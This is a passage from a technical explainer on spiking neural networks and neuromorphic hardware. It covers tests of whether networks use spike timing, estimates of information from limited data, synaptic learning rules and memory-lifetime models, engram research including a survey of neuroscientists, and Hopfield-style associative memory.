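2. Alter the spikes so that one feature disappears and others survive.
3. Give the altered spikes to the timing decoder and to the network itself. If only the decoder gets worse, the network probably ignores the feature.

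| Alteration | What survives | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Move each spike by a random amount (jitter) | Each neuron's count | Intervals between spikes, synchrony |
| Move all of one neuron's spikes by the same amount | Counts, intervals within each neuron | Timing between neurons |
| Exchange spikes between neurons within a time step | Total activity at each step | Which neuron fired, and each neuron's count |
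| Exchange a neuron's responses between trials of the same stimulus | That neuron's typical counts and times | Correlations with other neurons on a single trial |
| Reverse the recording | Counts, synchrony, lengths of intervals | Order |

Repeating the jitter test with larger and larger shifts shows how precise the timing has to be. If accuracy holds at shifts of 2 milliseconds and falls at 10, the network needs a timing resolution somewhere between the two.

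Jittering spike times can accidentally change spike counts. If two of a neuron's spikes land on the same step, a format that allows one spike per step merges them, so the investigator has to recount after every alteration. A network may also fail on jittered input because it wasn't trained on such input, even if the spike times carried no information about the answer. If retraining on jittered data restores the network's accuracy, the task doesn't require exact times, although the original network may still have relied on them.

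Rate and latency are hard to separate because strong input tends to produce both early spikes and many spikes. *Coding Properties of Mouse Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dual-Peak Patterns* reports that first-spike times and counts were partly redundant in the retina, probably for this reason. An investigator can separate them by comparing cases with equal counts, such as the inputs of 0.3 and 0.25 above, where only the times differ.

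### Measuring information from limited data

A decoder's score depends on the decoder as well as the spikes. Mutual information measures how much a response R reveals about a stimulus S without assuming any particular decoder:

I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) log₂[p(s,r)/(p(s)p(r))]

The sum runs over all pairs of stimulus and response, and p denotes probability. If two stimuli are equally likely, a neuron that always fires for one and never for the other provides 1 bit of information about which one occurred. A neuron that fires on 90% of trials with the first stimulus and 10% of trials with the second provides 0.53 bits. The spike count is determined by the full spike pattern, so it can never carry more information than the pattern does.

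Estimating the probabilities from a finite number of trials makes the information estimate too high. Suppose a neuron's spikes are unrelated to the stimulus, all 1,024 ten-step patterns are equally likely, and an experimenter records 100 trials of each of two stimuli. The true information is zero, but the average estimate is about 0.9 bits out of a possible 1, because most patterns that occur do so only once, and a pattern seen once appears to identify its stimulus perfectly. For spike counts, which have far fewer possible values, the average estimate is only about 0.03 bits. Small samples can therefore make a timing code appear to carry more information than a rate code when neither carries any.

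Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) warn that this bias can be as large as the true value. Their software toolbox for such analyses, *MINT*, includes six methods of correcting it. Another safeguard is to shuffle the stimulus labels and recalculate. In the example, the shuffled data would also give about 0.9 bits, which shows that the original figure is an artefact. Lorenz and colleagues recommend direct estimates only for up to two or three neurons. For larger populations, they first reduce the data, for instance with a decoder. Testing the decoder on unseen trials avoids inflating the estimate, but a poor decoder will miss information that the spikes carry.

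The bias in the example falls below 0.01 bits with 100,000 trials, which are far easier to run on a chip than in an animal. The trials must use varied inputs from each category, because a deterministic chip would otherwise give the same response each time.

### What trained networks use

Yu and colleagues tested whether networks trained with surrogate gradients learn from spike timing. In one task, the interval between paired spikes helped to distinguish two classes. The network scored about 95%, but as the researchers moved more spikes to random times, accuracy fell to about 75%, the level that firing rates alone allowed. In another task, three groups of neurons had balanced spike counts, and the answer depended on which two groups fired together. The network was almost perfect, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the synchrony.

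Their harder tests used spoken words. The Spiking Heidelberg Digits, a standard benchmark, contains recordings of the digits 0 to 9 in German and English, for 20 classes. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes how a model of the inner ear converts each recording into spikes on 700 channels. Yu and colleagues found that an ordinary network could classify these recordings surprisingly well from spike counts alone, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a network uses spike timing.

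To remove the counts, the team dropped channels that were often almost silent, along with a few recordings, then deleted random spikes until each remaining channel had the same count in every recording. A network given only counts then scored at chance, 5%. The spiking network reached 23.32%, and one that could also learn its connection delays reached 47.86%. On Spiking Speech Commands, a similar benchmark with chance at 2.8%, the scores were 14.69% and 32.60%. Both networks scored above chance without the counts, so they must have used timing. The scores probably understate how much timing information the original recordings contain, because deleting spikes destroys some of it.

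Jitter gave a less clear result. When the team moved each spike separately by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, the network stayed more than 10 percentage points above the count-only network. Moving all of a neuron's spikes together by a similar amount removed the whole advantage. Yu and colleagues conclude that timing between neurons matters more than intervals within a neuron. But separate shifts partly cancel out, so if a neuron has nine spikes, their average time moves by only about 8 milliseconds in the first test, compared with 25 in the second. The network may simply have relied on roughly when each channel was active.

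Playing the recordings backwards reduced accuracy on the full data to below that of the count-only network, and the drop was larger for the network with learned delays. Reversal preserves spike counts and synchrony, so the networks must have learned something about the order of spikes.

*Spiking Neural Networks for Temporal Processing* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested benchmarks by training one network normally and another without memory. The second network processed each time step separately, with no membrane potential carried over.

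| Benchmark | Normal network | Each step alone |
|---|---|---|
| DvsGesture (hand and arm gestures) | 95.14% | 94.44% |
| CIFAR10-DVS (images moved before an event camera) | 78.50% | 80.00% |
| Spiking Heidelberg Digits | 86.48% | 68.51% |
| Spiking Speech Commands | 67.13% | 44.97% |

The gesture benchmark requires almost no information about timing, since one moment usually shows enough of the gesture. *Delay Neural Networks (DeNN) for exploiting temporal information in event-based datasets* (2025) also reports good accuracy on it after only a few steps. This may be why the SpiNNaker 2 gesture network lost so little accuracy when its memory limited it to one second of each gesture. Speech requires memory, but a network can use memory without using precise timing, for example by counting spikes over a whole word.

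Ma and colleagues therefore proposed harder tasks. In one, a channel carries 100 random bits while a second channel marks nine of them, and the network has to report how many of the marked bits are ones. The network can infer little about the answer from the two channels' spike counts. A standard leaky network without feedback scored 29.60%. If ones and zeros are equally common, always answering "four" would score 24.6%, so the network had learned very little. With feedback connections it reached 53.35%, and a more elaborate neuron model reached 100%. The neuron model can thus limit which codes a network can use.

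Learned delays also help on ordinary benchmarks, but less than on the count-free data. In *Combining Convolution and Delay Learning in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), learned delays raised accuracy on the Heidelberg digits from 86.28% to 91.51%. Setting every delay to 21 steps, the average of the learned values, already gave 88.19%. Over a third of the gain therefore came from longer delays rather than from learning a separate delay for each neuron. The baseline's accuracy also varied by almost five points between runs. *Delays in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) found a gain from 92.0% to 94.1% for neurons that adapt to their own firing, but none for a recurrent type without adaptation.

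Delays can change where an investigator should look for a spiking network's memory. Lammers (2023), in *Memory Mechanisms in Spiking Neural Networks*, trained networks to estimate rotation speed from an event camera. The networks with learned delays or feedback connections accumulated almost no input in their membrane potentials. They kept their memory in the delays or the feedback, so recording their potentials would have revealed little about earlier input.

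### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether spikes carry information in their rate or their timing. Early recordings showed that stronger stimuli make sensory nerves fire faster, and *Bracket Coding* notes that average rates later explained major aspects of what neurons respond to and how animals behave. Cortical neurons also fire at irregular intervals, which a classic modelling study cited in *Temporal resolution of spike coding in feedforward networks* took as a sign that the cortex counts spikes across a population.

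A 1995 experiment by Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski weakened the argument from irregularity. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, recount that cortical neurons driven by a constant current fired at variable times. Under a rapidly fluctuating current, which is more like natural input, spikes recurred at the same times, to within about a millisecond. This shows that neurons can fire precisely, but not that the brain uses the precision.

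The speed of vision is another argument that spikes carry information in their timing. *Spike-based Neuromorphic Computing for Next-Generation Computer Vision* (Hasan, Schuman and colleagues, 2023) cites work from 1996 which found that the brain can recognize an image with one spike passing through each layer of the visual cortex. That leaves no time to count a single neuron's spikes, but the brain could still use a count across many neurons, which can be just as fast.

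The strongest evidence that spike timing carries information comes from experiments on rats, because the researchers controlled the timing. They stimulated two nearby sites in the cortex, either simultaneously or with a short gap between pulses, and trained the rats to report the difference. Panzeri and colleagues report that rats could detect gaps as short as 1 millisecond in the area for touch, 3 in the area for hearing and 15 in the area for vision. These gaps roughly match the precision with which neurons in each area encode natural stimuli. The rats' brains can evidently use such timing, but the experiments don't show that they normally do, because the pulses were artificial and the rats were trained.

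Studies of normal perception conflict on how much exact spike times matter. In one, millisecond spike times in the touch area predicted whether an animal would identify a texture correctly much better than coarser spike counts did. In another study of the same area, firing rates over several tens of milliseconds matched the animals' choices better than exact spike times did. Most of this evidence is observational, as Panzeri and colleagues acknowledge.

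The two sides are partly arguing about different timescales. Panzeri and colleagues put the coarsest resolution that preserves all the information at 2–5 milliseconds for touch, 5–10 for hearing and 10–100 for vision. *Timescales of Multineuronal Activity Patterns Reflect Temporal Structure of Visual Stimuli* (Jurjuţ, Nikolić and colleagues, 2011) reports patterns in the cat's visual cortex at every scale from synchrony to average rate. One area can also use several codes at once. *Local field potential phase and spike timing convey information* (Mazzoni, Kayser and colleagues, 2011) reports that phase and spike timing carried different visual features. For an artificial network too, a measured time resolution is more informative than the label "rate" or "timing".

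### Information that a decoder finds but the network ignores

Suppose a neuron fires once at step 2 for one category and once at step 8 for another. A decoder given the spike times can tell the categories apart perfectly. The neuron feeds an output neuron through a weight of 0.5, and the designer reads the output neuron's potential at step 10. If the output neuron has no leak, its potential is 0.5 in both cases, so the network cannot use the difference in timing. With a leak of b = 0.9, the potential is about 0.22 after the early spike and 0.41 after the late one, so the spike times can affect the answer.

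Brains also don't use all the information they encode. Panzeri and colleagues cite work in which a decoder used neural activity to tell stimuli apart more accurately than the animal did. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* attributes confirmation bias to people's selective use of the evidence their cortex encodes.

Intersection information, which MINT can calculate, is the part of the stimulus information in the spikes that also informs the choice. A simpler measure is how often the decoder and the animal, or the network, are both right on the same trial. This needs a baseline, because a decoder and a network that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of trials by chance. Easy stimuli raise the figure further, since both tend to succeed on them, so agreement above the baseline doesn't prove that the network uses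 what the decoder found.

Altering the spikes inside the network gives a more direct answer. This is difficult in a brain, because neighbouring neurons respond at different times and stimulating them together unpredictably changes the information they carry. On a digital chip that can replay a run exactly, an investigator can move one hidden neuron's spikes by a single time step, keep all other settings the same and compare the outputs. On a mixed-signal chip, the test must be repeated many times to separate the effect from noise. If the output stays the same over many inputs, either it doesn't depend on that neuron's timing or other neurons supply the same information. Moving the spikes of all the neurons that carry the information can show which explanation is right.

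## How learning stores information in synapses

A chip that learns while it runs changes its synaptic weights in response to its own activity, so what the weights mean depends on the rule that changed them. Most such rules derive from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them strengthens. Poo and colleagues (2016) recount in *What is memory?* that Hebb expected this process to form "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that hold a memory because they were active together when the animal acquired it.

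### Learning from local activity

The simplest Hebbian rule multiplies the activity of the two neurons:

Δw = ηxy

Δw is the change in the weight, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is the learning rate. The rule ignores which neuron fired first. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity takes the order into account, which is why Gerstner and Sjostrom (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, call it a "temporally asymmetric" form of Hebbian learning. If the output spike comes Δt milliseconds after the input spike, a common version of the rule is:

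Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ) when Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋e^(−|Δt|/τ) when Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible increase and decrease in the weight, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes grows. If A₊ and A₋ are both 0.01 and τ is 20 ms, an input spike 10 ms before the output spike raises the weight by 0.01 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.006. With a gap of 40 ms, the increase is about 0.001. If the input spike comes 10 ms after the output spike, the weight falls by about 0.006.

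A chip can apply this rule without storing spike times. Each input spike sets a trace to 1, and the trace decays with the same time constant. When the output spike arrives 10 ms later, the trace has fallen to 0.61. The chip multiplies it by 0.01 and adds the result to the weight. Output spikes set a second trace, which the chip uses to reduce the weight.

Strengthening a synapse tends to lead to further strengthening, because a stronger synapse is more likely to make the receiving neuron fire just after an input. In *Competitive Hebbian learning through spike-timing-dependent synaptic plasticity*, Song, Miller and Abbott (2000) found that the timing rule alone can still produce a stable distribution of strengths if each synapse has a maximum strength.

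Neither rule depends on whether the activity was useful. A three-factor rule adds a signal such as reward, which often arrives well after the spikes that led to it. The pairing of spikes therefore leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, and the weight changes only when the third signal arrives. Suppose the pairing above leaves a trace of 0.006 that decays with a time constant of one second. A reward of 1 after one second raises the weight by about 0.002, a punishment of −1 lowers it by the same amount, and with no signal the weight stays the same.

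The third signal can also be an error. In *Material-Timescale Matching in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks for Continual Myoelectric Decoding*, Kipelkin (2026) simulated a network in which each output neuron receives the difference between the network's answer and the correct one. Each hidden neuron receives a sum of these errors, weighted by the strengths of its outgoing connections. This comes close to gradient training, in which backpropagation gives every neuron its own error signal. *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity* describes such neuron-specific signals as unlikely in the brain.

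An investigator who has the training examples and the error measure can repeat gradient training. But repeating learning under a local rule would take an exact replay of the chip's whole run, because each weight depends on which spikes occurred close together, including those after the chip went into use.

The chip's number format also affects what it learns. If the 64 weight values on BrainScaleS-2 cover the range from 0 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.016 apart. An update of 0.006 then rounds to zero, and even a hundred such updates leave the weight unchanged. Stochastic rounding avoids this by raising the weight a full step with a probability of 38%, which gives the right change on average. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) used this method on the chip's built-in processors, which calculate with whole numbers.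 However, two synapses with the same history can end up with different weights. After a hundred updates of 0.006, the total change would average 0.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

### How new learning overwrites old

Synapses that keep learning lose old memories even if the hardware prevents weights from decaying. *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005) analyses this loss in synapses that are either weak or strong. Storing a memory pushes some synapses towards strong and the rest towards weak. Later activity pushes them again in random directions, and a synapse that responds no longer carries information about the original memory.

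Suppose N synapses store the memory, each receives r pushes per second and each push succeeds with probability q. The strength of the memory relative to the background of random changes is then roughly:

S(t) = q√N e^(−qrt)

Fusi and colleagues count a memory as lost when S falls to 1, which happens after ln(q√N)/(qr) seconds. They use typical firing rates in the brain to estimate one push every five seconds. If every push succeeds, a million synapses keep a memory for about 35 seconds. A billion synapses keep it for only about 52 seconds, because the lifetime grows with the logarithm of the number of synapses.

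Making synapses harder to change makes memories last longer but weakens them from the start. The best value of q gives a million synapses a memory lifetime of about half an hour, but even a new memory is then only 2.7 times as strong as the noise. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, call this trade-off the plasticity-rigidity dilemma. They explain that it did not appear in network models of the 1980s because those models let synaptic strengths grow without limit, which no physical synapse can do.

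In artificial networks, the same conflict appears as catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys performance on an earlier one. The theoretical lifetimes don't apply directly to these networks because they were calculated for random, unrelated memories. An artificial network can share weights between related tasks and rehearse old examples.

### Synapses with several speeds

Fusi and colleagues' solution gives each synapse a hidden level as well as a strength. A push toward the opposite strength always switches a synapse at level 1, but switches one at level 2 with probability 1/2, one at level 3 with probability 1/4, and so on. A push toward its current strength can move a synapse to a deeper level, where it is harder to change. When a synapse switches, it starts again at level 1 of the other strength. At any time, therefore, some synapses can easily store new information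 while others preserve what they have stored. Neuroscientists call a change in how easily a synapse changes "metaplasticity".

In this cascade model, a memory fades in proportion to 1/t^(3/4) instead of exponentially. Fusi and colleagues illustrate the gain with lifetimes of 14 hours for a million synapses and almost 60 days for a billion. Those figures leave out the numerical coefficients, however. The formula that they fitted to their simulations gives shorter times:

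| Type of synapse | Initial strength relative to noise, 1 million synapses | Lifetime, 1 million | Lifetime, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at every push | 1,000 | 35 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Changes rarely | 2.7 | 31 minutes | 16 hours |
| Cascade (12 levels for a million, 18 for a billion) | 200 | 1.6 hours | 4 days |

The cascade still does far better than either simple design, since it combines a strong new memory with a long lifetime.

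Benna and Fusi went further by letting information flow both ways between fast and slow variables. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the weight. Learning adds liquid to it or removes some, and the change slowly spreads to the other beakers. For beaker k in the middle of the row:

Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

Here u is the liquid level, C the size of a beaker and g the width of a tube. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube half as wide, so each beaker responds about four times more slowly than the one before. The slowest timescale with m beakers is 2^(2m+1) steps. If the synapse stores one memory a minute, this timescale is about 8.5 hours with four beakers and about four years with ten.

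The memory now fades as 1/√t, which is about as slow as possible. With any slower power law, old changes would pile up and the weight would grow without limit. The memory's lifetime becomes almost proportional to the number of synapses, whereas in earlier models with limited weights it grew at most as the square root of that number. For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi calculate that this makes the lifetime almost ten million times longer.

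The model reproduces several findings about memory. A synapse that has been strengthened many times in a row recovers quickly from a later weakening, because the deeper beakers refill the first. Repetition works best at moderate intervals, because a beaker overflows when repetitions are too close together, and the liquid settles between repetitions when they are too far apart.

Benna and Fusi also proposed testing their model directly by strengthening and weakening a synapse at random, perhaps a thousand times, and measuring the correlation between its present and past strength. The model predicts that this correlation falls linearly with the logarithm of the time between measurements. Forgetting in people often follows a power law, but the exponent varies between experiments, so this pattern can't show whether synapses work this way. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) cites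 modelling work in which a synapse needed at least three such variables to match laboratory results. It adds that the slow variables might be in different brain areas from the fast ones.

The model's memory tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes but drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. That could be a problem for memristors, which often respond more to pulses in one direction than in the other.

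### Hidden variables in hardware

Giotis, Serb and colleagues built a two-speed version from titanium dioxide memristors (*Palimpsest memories stored in memristive synapses*, 2022). A voltage pulse changes the resistance of these devices considerably. Most of the change fades, but a small part remains, and repeated pulses add to it. The resistance at any moment therefore acts as the first beaker, and the value it returns to acts as the second.

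Giotis and colleagues stored the pattern 101100 in six devices by writing it repeatedly, then wrote the exact opposite, 010011, three times. The third attempt replaced the old pattern completely, but the old pattern then came back without being rewritten. Recovery took longer after each attempt. Someone who read the devices only just after the last write would therefore have missed the old pattern. In more than 80% of simulations with realistic noise, at least 80% of the old pattern returned after the third overwrite. The team also studied a network of 100 such synapses, but only in simulation.

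Atoui and colleagues put a more detailed synapse on BrainScaleS-2. Its total weight w has an early part h, which drifts back to a resting value h₀, and a late part z, which lasts:

w = h + h₀z

The late part (z) changes only if the early part (h) has moved far enough from its resting value (h₀) and the neuron has produced enough of a simulated protein. If h₀ = 0.4, a total weight of 0.6 could mean h = 0.6 and z = 0, or h = 0.4 and z = 0.5. Without further input, the first weight falls back to 0.4 unless there is enough protein to make the change last, while the second stays at 0.6.

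The experiment covered a single synapse, and its calculated weight did not control the circuit. The team used the neurons' adaptation current to represent calcium at the synapse. An investigator who recorded that current without knowing this would mistake part of the learning rule for a property of the neuron.

Kipelkin tested whether a two-speed synapse reduces forgetting in a practical task. The simulated network identified seven hand grips from electrical signals in the forearm. For each of ten people, it learned from ten recording sessions in order, and the signals changed between sessions. Accuracy averaged over the grips was 43.9% with a fast-fading memristor model, 45.9% with a persistent one and 51.6% with both together. Guessing would give about 14%. In a separate test with artificial signal changes, accuracy peaked at about 56.5% when the synapse forgot slightly faster than the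 signal changed. The best rate of forgetting therefore depends on the task, and a device that did well on unchanging data did not necessarily do well on changing signals.

Slow variables may also compensate for low-precision weights. In *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables*, Benna and Fusi attribute much of the difficulty of on-chip learning to the small number of values a weight can take. They propose synapses that combine several low-precision variables, and the number of memories these synapses preserve grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses per neuron.

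### What the weights reveal

A copy of the weights shows which inputs can drive each neuron and how strongly. After Hebbian learning, it also gives a rough average of the inputs that were active when the neuron fired. The individual patterns can't always be recovered from this average. If a neuron learns the input patterns 1100 and 0011, and each active input adds 0.1 to its weight, all four weights rise by 0.1. Learning 1010 and 0101 instead would produce the same weights. Comparing many neurons may resolve the ambiguity if they responded to different patterns.

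Some input spikes leave no lasting change in a synapse's weight. In the timing example, if one input spike arrives 10 ms before an output spike and another arrives 10 ms after it, the two changes cancel, and the final weight is the same as if neither input spike had occurred.

The memory lifetimes above are the best case for someone reading weights, because Fusi and colleagues assume an observer who knows every relevant synaptic strength and the exact pattern of changes the memory first produced. An investigator can obtain that pattern by copying the weights immediately before and after a learning event. Without these copies, a memory may still affect the weights but be impossible to distinguish from other memories.

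Weights also don't show how firmly the network holds what it has learned. Two strong synapses in the cascade model have the same weight, but the next push towards weak will switch one at level 1 and has only a 1 in 512 chance of switching one at level 10. In the beaker model, equal weights can change differently even without new learning. When the first beaker is at 0.5, the weight falls to about 0.44 in one step if the second beaker is empty, but rises to about 0.54 if the second is at 0.8.

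Software can add hidden variables too. Some methods against catastrophic forgetting penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) treats this penalty as a form of metaplasticity because it depends on each synapse's history of updates. An investigator needs the stored penalties as well as the weights to predict what such a network will learn next.

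### Learning in delays and thresholds

A network can learn without changing any weight. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, each with a weight of 0.4. If its threshold is 0.3, either input makes it fire. If a learning rule raises the threshold to 0.7, the neuron fires only when both inputs arrive together, so it now computes "and" instead of "or" with the same weights.

Delays can store the order of events. If a neuron needs two inputs to arrive together, and input A takes 10 ms longer to arrive than input B, the neuron fires when A spikes 10 ms before B. Swapping the two delays makes it respond to B followed by A, even though the weights stay the same.

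According to Atoui and colleagues, the processors built into BrainScaleS-2 can change neuron settings and the pattern of connections, as well as weights, while the network runs. A full account of what such a chip has learned must therefore include all three. Two networks with the same weights, delays and thresholds can still respond differently for a while if their membrane potentials or temporary synaptic changes differ.

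### Where the brain keeps long-term memories

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram, a term from the German zoologist Richard Semon. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes a 2012 method that let researchers activate an engram deliberately. They labelled the neurons in a rodent's hippocampus that were active during learning, so that light could later switch them on. When the light came on, the animal behaved as if it remembered. Later experiments erased memories, linked them and created artificial ones.

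These experiments show that particular groups of cells can produce or prevent recall. They give less evidence about which feature of the cells stores the memory, because light makes a neuron fire directly, whether the stored change is in its incoming synapses, its excitability or elsewhere. Erasing particular synapses gives more specific evidence, but a synapse may be necessary for recall without storing the whole memory.

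Other evidence does suggest that long-term memory has a stable physical form. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that people keep their memories after surgery in which deep cooling stops the brain's electrical activity. Drugs that block the production of new proteins disrupt a memory when given around the time of learning, but one study found no effect on recall when animals received them six or more days later.

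Synapses are the leading candidate for where the brain stores long-term memories. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, though conclusive evidence was still missing. The molecules in a synapse wear out much faster than a memory does, which makes it hard to explain how synapses could store memories for so long. PsyPost's *Scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* reports a possible explanation, in which a protein called KIBRA marks the strengthened synapses and keeps a strengthening enzyme attached to them while individual molecules are replaced.

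Some evidence also contradicts Hebb's idea that cells active together wire together. A study summarized in Carboncopies (2025) found that neurons active during learning had no strong preference for connecting to one another. They had expanded their connections through endings that each form several synapses, whether or not the receiving neurons had also been active. Some individual synapses had also grown stronger.

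Proposals for storage outside synaptic strength include lasting changes in a neuron's ion channels, chemical marks that affect its genes, the net of material around it and the insulation of its fibres. Ion-channel changes would resemble a learned threshold on a chip, and insulation changes would resemble a learned delay, because insulation affects how fast spikes travel. Smythies (2015), in *Off the beaten track*, reviewed three more speculative hypotheses about molecular storage. Several mechanisms may work together or duplicate one another. Neuroscientists also disagree about how stable the memory trace is in whole circuits. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last—dynamic ensembles or static synapses?* contrasts stable synapses with "representational drift", in which the activity representing the same information gradually changes.

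The 2016 review by Poo and colleagues claimed a "clear consensus" that engrams reside in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim by surveying 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible because a synapse's strength depends on its molecules and is not stored separately as a number.

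Respondents were more divided on whether a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, down to its biomolecules, could in theory reveal at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze. 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

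Survey respondents also estimated the probability that a brain preserved with chemicals and cold, under ideal conditions, would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Engram specialists gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the other neuroscientists, though the difference could be due to chance.

Only 12.1% of the invited specialists and 7.3% of the other invitees responded, and most respondents came from one field, computational and systems neuroscience. One of the survey's authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation. The invitation did not mention brain preservation, which reduces the risk that enthusiasts for it replied at a higher rate.

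Respondents also estimated the probability that it is theoretically possible to make a digital copy of a brain that would reproduce the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% using only the preserved structure and general data about the species, and 62% with recordings from the same animal's living brain cells as well.

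## How a stored pattern is recalled from a partial cue

An associative memory retrieves an item from part of its content, whereas a conventional computer uses the item's address, the number of the memory location that holds it. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a stored journal reference, which an associative memory should be able to complete from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)".

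In Hopfield's network, recall begins with the partial cue, which sets the starting activity. The units then adjust to one another until the network settles into a stable pattern. This pattern is called an attractor if the network moves towards it from nearby starting points. The starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction.

### The Hopfield network

Each of the N units is either active (1) or inactive (−1). Hopfield wrote 0 for inactive, but the ±1 version in Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026), *Learning About Learning*, is easier to work with. The storage rule sets the weight between units i and j to:

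wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

The sum runs over all stored patterns, ξᵢ is the value of unit i in each pattern, and no unit connects to itself. Storing a pattern therefore raises the weight between two units that have the same value in it and lowers the weight between two that differ, which is a form of Hebbian learning.

To recall a pattern, the network repeatedly picks a unit at random and adds up its weighted inputs:

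hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the current value of unit j. Unit i becomes 1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if hᵢ is negative. The process ends when no unit would change.

Hopfield proved that it does end by defining an energy, a term from the physics of magnets that has nothing to do with a chip's power use:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The sum runs over every i and j. Each time a unit flips to match its input, E falls by 2|hᵢ|. A network has a finite number of states, so E can't fall forever. The proof requires each pair of units to have the same weight in both directions and the units to update one at a time.

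Suppose eight units store two patterns:

A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

B = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

The weights are (AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ)/8. If the first unit of A flips to −1, it receives these inputs:

| Sending unit | Weight to unit 1 | Value of sending unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.25 |

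The total is 0.75, so unit 1 returns to 1 and the energy falls from −1.5 to −3. The other seven units already have the same sign as their inputs, so the network recovers A in any update order.

The same three weights restore unit 1 if it flips in B. Storing a pattern raised or lowered each of the network's 28 weights by 0.125. The two patterns' changes add up to 0.25 or −0.25 in 12 weights and cancel in the other 16, such as the one between units 1 and 3. No single weight holds either pattern. If the connection between units 1 and 2 were removed, unit 1 would still receive 0.5 and recover.

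An investigator who has only the weights can find out what this small network stores by running it from all 256 possible states. Each run ends in one of four attractors: A, B and their mirror images, in which every sign is reversed. The investigator can't tell from the weights which pattern in each mirror pair was stored, because reversing every sign in a pattern leaves all the products ξᵢξⱼ unchanged.

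### How many patterns fit

A and B don't interfere because they agree on exactly half their units. Random patterns usually agree on slightly more or less than half, which adds noise to each unit's input. When the network is in one of P stored patterns, each unit receives a signal of about 1 in the right direction, plus noise from the other patterns with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). A unit flips wrongly if the noise outweighs the signal, and each wrong unit adds noise to the rest.

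In a large network, the errors start to cause further errors when the network stores about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Just below this limit, a recalled pattern has only one or two per cent of its units wrong. Above it, the network drifts to states that only weakly resemble the stored patterns. According to Hopfield, overloading makes every memory irretrievable unless the network has some way of forgetting.

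*Oscillator-Based Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) gives a stricter limit, proportional to N/log N. The limits differ because the first allows a few wrong units. If every unit of every pattern must be right, the usual estimate is N/(4 ln N), or about 36 patterns for 1,000 units.

In Hopfield's simulations of 100 units, recall got worse as more patterns were stored. With five patterns, nearly all were stable. With 15, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. Hopfield also tried keeping only the sign of each weight, which is relevant to chips with low-precision synapses. Nine patterns then produced about as many errors as 12 did with full weights. When he instead limited the weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and kept adding patterns, the network retained recent patterns and lost old ones.

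### Why dense associative memories store more

The number of patterns a network can hold depends on how strongly partly matching patterns pull on it. Caprioti and colleagues measure the match by the overlap:

m = (1/N) Σ ξᵢsᵢ

An overlap m of 1 means the state matches the stored pattern perfectly, 0 means the two are uncorrelated, and −1 means every unit is flipped. Apart from a constant, the classical energy is −(N/2) times the sum of m² over all stored patterns. Each pattern's pull is the slope of its term, which is proportional to m, so a pattern with an overlap of 0.2 pulls a fifth as hard as a perfect match.

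Dense associative memories replace the square with a steeper function. With a fourth power, the pull is proportional to m³, so the same pattern pulls only 0.8% as hard as a perfect match. The network can then store many more patterns before their combined noise matters. With an exponential function, capacity can grow exponentially with the number of units. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) notes that one such model is closely related to attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. The paper's own results concern the stability of stored patterns and do not establish how much damage to a cue the network can repair.

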